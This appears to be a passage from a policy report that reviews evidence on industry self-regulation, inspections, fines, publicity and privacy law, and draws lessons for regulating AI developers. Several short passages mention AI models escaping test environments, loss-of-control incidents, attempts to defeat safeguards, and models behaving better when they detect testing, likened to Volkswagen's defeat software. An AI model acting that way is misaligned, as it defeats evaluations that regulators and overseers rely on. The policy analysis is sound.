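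Its structure resembled that of an AI safety framework. Each company set its own targets for reducing pollution, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

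King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. It used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American factories must file with the EPA, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. By 1996, 160 of the firms were members, including most of the largest.

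King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility based on its size and its part of the industry. They made these adjustments because members had bigger plants and made different products, so comparing total pollution would have been misleading. A facility that emitted more than expected counted as relatively dirty. They then measured how relative pollution changed from year to year.

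Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they warned against concluding that membership made firms worse. They were more confident that it had not helped. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

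The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox credited mainly public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Although no statute made Responsible Care's codes binding, some of that pressure came from a 1986 federal law that required plants to report their emissions. The reports let neighbours and journalists see which plants polluted most, and King and Lenox could not have done their study without them.

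In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants owned by members emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants owned by other firms, a worse result than King and Lenox had found. But they also found that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from air pollution.

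#### Outside certification

The association replaced the old codes with a management system in the early 2000s and later required members to have outside auditors certify that system. In the trade press, Basta called the programme's development "remarkable" and thought the chemical industry now led American manufacturing in this area. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that said the research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme.

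It is less clear whether certification reduced pollution. Auditors certify that a company has a working system for setting and reviewing goals, so a company with modest goals can pass. Such a company might also pass Illinois's AI audits.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which another scholar had credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessments, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. This suggests that an industry programme can work well when a regulator is ready to act on its findings, though nuclear operators also competed with each other much less than chemical firms or AI developers do.

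### Online platforms and the EU disinformation code

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first companies to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised to cut off advertising money from sites that spread falsehoods, label political advertisements and help researchers. A revised code in 2022 was much more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Each company chose which ones to accept. Twitter, now X, withdrew from the code in May 2023.

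The companies that stayed only partly kept their promises. *But did they really?*, an academic review of their early 2023 reports, found that some figures were missing or unreliable. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), by EDMO, a European network of researchers and fact-checkers, examined the first half of 2024. It found a "clear gap" between what Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had promised and what anyone could verify, Euronews reported.

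#### What the law added

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include disinformation. On 13 February 2025 the European Commission recognised the code on disinformation under the Act, effective 1 July. The Commission says that following the code in full may now count as a suitable way of reducing the risk. Independent auditors must check every year whether platforms keep the commitments they signed, and a platform that gets a negative finding has a month to act on the auditor's recommendations.

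The code remains voluntary, and any signatory may leave, according to IRIS Merlin's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. A platform that leaves must still meet the duty in the underlying law, as with the EU's AI code.

#### What the platforms dropped

In January 2025, weeks before the code gained this status, the platforms filed new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* counted 132 measures and found that the average number a platform accepted had fallen by 31%, from about 77 to 53. Commitments to support fact-checkers fell most, by 64%.

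| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 |

Some of the explanations point directly to the new legal status. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures, saying that terms such as "media literacy" and "critical thinking" were too vague. That is a fair concern for a company facing an annual audit, but LinkedIn had accepted the same terms when nobody would audit its compliance. It also called the fact-checking measures disproportionate to its risks, although its own assessment had rated election misinformation a "high" risk. TikTok kept some fact-checking promises on condition that similar services did the same, much as AI companies have made their promises to pause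 conditional on what competitors do.

Politics probably mattered as well. Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they banned it, and Google's ban was a response to a separate EU law.

The cuts may also have changed less in practice than it appears from the numbers. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checkers, complained that some platforms were formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years. A shorter list of commitments that companies expect to keep could be worth more than a long one they don't expect to keep, but only if they follow through.

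#### Has disinformation fallen?

There is no sign so far that the code's new status has reduced disinformation. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) compared the spring of 2025 with October, three months after the change took effect. Fact-checkers examined 500 posts per platform in each of four countries, covering six platforms, and widely viewed posts were more likely to be selected. The posts all concerned contentious topics such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, so the results do not describe everything people see.

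The share of sampled posts that were false or misleading rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, and stayed at about 15% on Facebook and 11% on X. LinkedIn had the lowest share, about 1%, despite having dropped half its commitments, which suggests that a platform's audience and purpose matter more than the commitments it signs. Three months is a short time to judge a legal change, but platforms also did little in a later test. Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* describes how researchers reported more than 300 misleading videos to the two platforms. YouTube never answered, and TikTok restricted only a small minority.

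The platforms' audits first covered the code in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The companies had not published all of those audits by 1 December 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), so there is no overall result for the code yet. Scott and Jahangir add that the documents do not show whether users are safe.

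EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group critical of the code from the start, objects that the code never defines success. A platform can report how many posts it labelled or accounts it banned without showing that disinformation reached fewer people. The Commission has not treated a broken promise under the code as an offence in itself. It fined X in 2025 for breaches of the Act, two and a half years after X had left the code.

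### How much of this applies to AI?

The car regulation is the best evidence that turning a pledge into law can change what large companies do, but AI regulators would find it hard to copy. It relied on a number that officials could calculate for every manufacturer, and no equivalent number shows whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate.

The AI duties that are easiest to check, such as publishing a framework, mostly require companies to produce documents. Responsible Care shows that a company can adopt many procedures without reducing the harm they are supposed to prevent. King and Lenox could find this out only because the law required factories to publish data on the harm itself. Comparable data for AI might include every escape from a test environment or every successful attempt to defeat a model's safeguards, counted by a common definition. OpenAI gave the public one total for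 its loss-of-control incidents and California another, which shows how far the industry is from having such data.

Where legislators do set a measurable standard for AI, companies will have a reason to train models to pass the test. Even if nobody intends it, a model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which would have much the same result as Volkswagen's software. The remedy in Volkswagen's case was to test the cars in ordinary use, which researchers could do without permission by borrowing or renting them. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but they cannot test one that a company uses only internally unless a regulator has the power to demand access.

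The disinformation code suggests that companies will reconsider their voluntary commitments, and abandon some, once auditors are about to check them. The large developers have not abandoned the EU's AI code in this way, but they knew when they signed it that the AI Act backed it. Companies that made promises at Seoul had no such warning that legal obligations would follow. Legislators who want to preserve those promises might do better to write them into a statute than to give legal weight to a list from which companies can remove items.

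AI also differs from cars in timing. Seventeen years passed between the carmakers' pledge and the first year a binding limit covered every new car. The EU had time to wait for the pledge to fail because cars changed slowly and each year of delay did only a little more damage. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a single release could cause the harms that most concern legislators.

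## Do inspections, fines and prosecutions change how firms behave?

Inspections, modest fines and bad publicity have all made American firms safer or cleaner. In some cases, when a regulator punished one firm, others improved almost as much as that firm did. European privacy law has a more mixed record. Websites cut their use of tracking companies when the law took effect, but by one measure the overall reduction had disappeared by the end of the year. Nobody has shown whether criminal settlements with large companies reduce reoffending.

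The effects of enforcement are hard to measure because regulators usually inspect firms that are already dangerous. Inspected firms may therefore have worse records than others even if inspections help. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector visits. The most convincing studies avoid these problems by comparing similar firms that regulators treated differently because of a lottery or an arbitrary cut-off.

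### Workplace inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections had reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. There was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of injuries in firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

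The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business. The estimate for sales was imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

Levine's comparison of the study to a clinical trial slightly overstates its strength, because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw without being picked and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. For this reason, the Department of Labor rates the evidence as "moderate" in its review. The study also covered only single-site firms in hazardous Californian industries, which are very different from a multinational technology company.

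The same three economists later studied a real lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used from 2001 to 2010 to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by only 3% over about four years. A difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if inspections had no effect.

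The 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen and, within three years, had inspected about a quarter of the others. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. But they had committed to the method behind the 3% figure before they saw the results, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing a method that would produce a flattering estimate.

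Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme by comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA put them on its priority list for inspection. Inspections reduced one measure of injuries by 20%, but only in the following year, and had no detectable effect on the other measures. Employers reported these injury rates themselves.

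An inspection therefore seems to prevent some injuries, though probably not many, and it may still be worth the money. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, while Levine very roughly valued the benefits of a Californian one at $230,000 over five years, based on a 26% fall in injury costs. With a 4% fall, the same method gives about $35,000. Neither figure subtracts what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

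### Publicity about violations

In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever its penalties at a workplace passed $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used these thresholds to study other workplaces nearby. Factories near one fined $41,000 were probably much like factories near one fined $39,000, except that managers near the $41,000 fine were more likely to read about it in the newspaper.

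OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so a penalty above the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. When a workplace's penalty was above the threshold, OSHA later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, about 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, or 73% of the usual 2.3. The standard error in Johnson's appendix is 0.64, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations.

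The paper's best-known claim is that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) explains the calculation. In the three years after a release, OSHA typically carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and found roughly 30% fewer violations. An earlier study found that an inspection reduced later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30% and dividing by 48% gives 194, and the published figure of 210 presumably comes from less rounded numbers.

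This equivalence depends heavily on the area chosen. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), counted only workplaces within five kilometres and put it at "at least 40" inspections. The figure is also based on violations and doesn't directly measure injuries. But the draft found that serious accidents fell too. Groups of workplaces near a firm just above the threshold had 0.13 fewer inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital, a fall of 47%.

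Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, told Safety+Health that too many things affect workplace safety for anyone to attribute an improvement to a press release. Comparing firms on either side of the penalty threshold addresses much of this objection, because those other things should have been similar for both groups. His better point was that the policy gave no publicity to a firm with a hundred small violations but no large penalty. The first Trump administration ended the policy.

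Firms do not seem to have been reacting mainly to the risk of a fine. The releases had no effect on other industries or in places where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that employers feared workers would use the information, for example to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Employers may also have feared losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about it, and that company lawyers told OSHA's director their clients feared the releases more than the fines.

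### Fines for water pollution

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that a fine on one paper mill changed how other mills behaved. The study used monthly reports on two common water pollutants from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. In that time the authorities imposed only 24 fines for exceeding the limits, and the average fine was $48,000.

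Across all mills in the state, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% in the first year after a fine and by about 27% in the second. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward think managers learned from the fine that their regulator was willing to punish violations. Formal notices and orders that cost the mills nothing had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine did.

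The result is puzzling if firms weigh only the expected fine, as in Becker's theory. The mills committed 423 violations, and the authorities imposed about one fine for every 18 violations. The average violation cost only about $2,700. Either compliance was very cheap or managers feared something beyond the fine. Shimshack and Ward suggest they may have feared bad publicity, worse relations with the regulator and harsher treatment next time.

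The evidence has some weaknesses. Regulators did not impose fines at random, so mills might have been reacting to a tougher political climate that also led to the fines. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone. The mills measured their own pollution, although their reports were similar whether or not an inspector was present, and falsifying them was a crime. Violations were already rare, at little more than 1% of monthly readings, so cutting them by two-thirds prevented only a small number.

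Other research has found broadly similar results. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the existing studies in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* and concluded that enforcement reduces pollution, as well as violations at both the punished plant and others. Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, agree that deterrence is important but think it has limits and cannot explain everything firms do.

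Penalizing repeat violators more heavily also seems to change how firms behave. The US Environmental Protection Agency watches repeat violators more closely and fines them more. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated in 2020 that if it stopped doing so, while collecting the same total in fines, air pollution damage would more than double. Their estimate comes from a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, because the agency never made that change.

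#### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is directly relevant to the audits that Illinois will require of AI developers. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned an auditor to each of these plants, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements.

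Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most. But the old system resembled Illinois's, in which the developer chooses the auditor.

In a second experiment in Gujarat, the same economists had the regulator roughly double its inspections of randomly chosen plants, but average pollution barely changed. The regulator punished only extreme polluters, and its own inspectors were already good at finding them.

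### Privacy law

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. These vendors often collect data about visitors. In the week after the law took effect, the number of vendors that these websites used for EU visitors fell by 15%.

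No regulator had imposed a large fine under the new law by then, so websites must have been reacting to the threat of one. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) reported in an earlier draft that websites facing larger potential penalties dropped more vendors, which supports that explanation.

By the end of 2018 the overall reduction in websites' use of vendors had disappeared. It lasted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most, according to Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg. The first big fine, €50 million against Google in France, came in January 2019. Websites may have found legal ways to use the vendors, or they may have concluded that regulators would be slow to act. Ireland's uncollected fines were later a sign of such slowness.

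Another study, by Lukic, Miller and Skiera, found a more lasting change. It compared 294 online publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, until the end of 2019. Tracking grew in both groups, but publishers subject to the GDPR ended up with about 15% fewer trackers than they would otherwise have had. The two studies also differ on advertising, where Lukic and colleagues found only a limited effect. Their study covered far fewer websites but had a clearer comparison group. Neither study's tracker count shows how much data each tracker collected.

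Websites were more likely to keep their biggest vendors than smaller ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% at first. The rise came mainly from growth in Google's and Facebook's relative shares. It also faded by the end of the year, except in advertising.

The effects on smartphone apps were larger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and some may have been careless with data, so their loss was not entirely harmful. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular. But the law applied to nearly the whole store at once, so it is hard to rule out other causes, such as Google's changes to its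 own rules.

### Criminal settlements with large companies

American prosecutors often settle with a large company instead of seeking a conviction. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them if the company pays a penalty and reforms within a set period. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, found that only about a quarter of the agreements from 2001 to 2012 required an outside monitor. In a later article, he found that prosecutors had charged an individual in only about a third of roughly 300 settlements up to 2014.

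Some companies settled repeatedly. The Swiss bank UBS settled cases over tax evasion in 2009, bid-rigging for municipal bond business in 2011 and interest-rate manipulation in 2012. In 2015 prosecutors cancelled the 2012 agreement because of further misconduct in currency trading, and UBS pleaded guilty. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then US deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before.

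Monaco's figure does not show how many companies reoffend after a settlement. It is also weak evidence of whether settlements work, because a bank with 100,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than a small firm. Researchers would need to compare companies that settled with similar ones that prosecutors convicted or left alone, and such companies are very hard to find.

The evidence on monitors has the same problem. Prosecutors tend to impose them on the companies they trust least, so those companies might reoffend more often even if monitors help. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether its agreements worked. In May 2025 the department told prosecutors to use monitors more sparingly, and it ended some monitorships early. These changes may eventually help researchers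 compare companies with and without monitors.

Garrett and the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell argued in 2020 that companies rarely test whether their compliance programmes work, partly because prosecutors or claimants could use a bad result against them. California's use of OpenAI's research in its lawsuit gives AI developers the same worry.

Boeing's case shows how weak a settlement can be. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. The agreement required no independent monitor. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a Boeing plane in flight. Prosecutors then decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal.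 In 2025 the Justice Department settled again without a conviction, and in November the judge dismissed the case.

Prosecuting individuals might deter managers more than fining their companies, since managers would risk prison instead of their shareholders' money. But the only person prosecutors charged over the 737 MAX was a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. There is no good study of whether companies behave better after prosecutors charge their executives.

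### Is visible, repeated enforcement better than a rare large fine?

These studies give uneven support to the different parts of a claim often drawn from them, that credible, visible and repeated enforcement works better than rare large fines.

The strongest evidence is for making penalties visible to other firms. Press releases changed the behaviour of firms that OSHA had not fined, and mills reacted to fines on their neighbours. There is also good evidence that the threat of punishment has to be credible. Notices without a penalty had no detectable effect on the mills, and extra inspections in Gujarat achieved little when they rarely led to punishment. The first FTC order against Facebook is a similar case, since for years the company had little reason to expect a penalty.

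The case for frequent punishment is weaker. Regulators rarely fined the paper mills, yet each fine had a large effect. Frequency seems to matter mainly because the effect of a fine fades. At the mills, it had more than halved by the second year. Inspections were the most routine form of enforcement in these studies, and they had the smallest effect in the federal lottery.

None of the studies directly compared many small fines with one very large one, so they do not show that large fines fail. *Certainty of Punishment*, a paper on regulatory compliance, notes that many studies have found fewer offences when punishment becomes more likely or harsher. OSHA's press releases also covered only its larger penalties, so publicising trivial fines might not have worked.

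The GDPR fits the theory only partly. Companies almost certainly knew about it, and they reacted before anyone had paid a large fine. The rebound during 2018 suggests that a threat loses its effect without enforcement, but the study of 294 publishers found a lasting reduction.

### Would it work on a handful of AI companies?

Deterrence may in one respect work better among a dozen AI companies than among thousands of factories, because regulators would not need a press release to get the industry's attention. Every large developer knows that California sued OpenAI, and most of them answer to the same attorney general. If a court orders OpenAI to isolate its experiments properly, its rivals will have good reason to check that their own are isolated.

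Publicity might also affect their staff. Johnson found that press releases worked only where workers had bargaining power. AI researchers have plenty, because their skills are scarce and rival companies want to hire them. If some would refuse to work for a developer that had lied about safety, a public finding could hurt it more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. This is speculation, and researchers may care more about pay or working on the best models.

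Other differences make deterrence less promising. Paper mills generally knew how to stay within their limits, and Shimshack and Ward thought accidental violations were unusual. An AI developer may not know how to keep its agents contained, however much it fears a penalty. The evidence therefore applies best to duties that a company can certainly perform, such as running a promised test, reporting an incident on time or describing its safeguards truthfully. It is less useful for predicting whether penalties would lead companies to invent new safeguards.

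Paper mills also discharged the same pollutants year after year. AI models change much faster, so a ruling about one model may leave it unclear what the company must do with the next. OpenAI could argue that a decision on GPT-5.3-Codex did not apply to a later model with different abilities. Regulators could reduce this problem by bringing cases about practices that continue from one model to the next, such as how a company logs its agents' actions.

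AI safety laws may have some of the GDPR's effect on competition. SB 53's revenue threshold protects small firms better than the GDPR did. But under the GDPR, websites kept their largest vendors even though smaller ones could also comply. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might similarly prefer a big developer with a large compliance department.

It will also be hard to tell whether enforcement against AI developers works. The Californian study needed 818 firms to detect a 9% fall in injuries, and Shimshack and Ward had 32,953 monthly readings from the mills they studied. Even if the few leading AI developers had to report safety failures every month, researchers would have few fines or court orders to study and no unaffected group of developers for comparison.

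Finally, these studies measured harms that are frequent and limited in size. Cutting water pollution violations by two-thirds is a great success, because a river can recover from the rest. The same cut would be much less reassuring if one of the remaining violations could help someone start a pandemic. Licensing might suit harms on that scale better, but none of these studies tested it.
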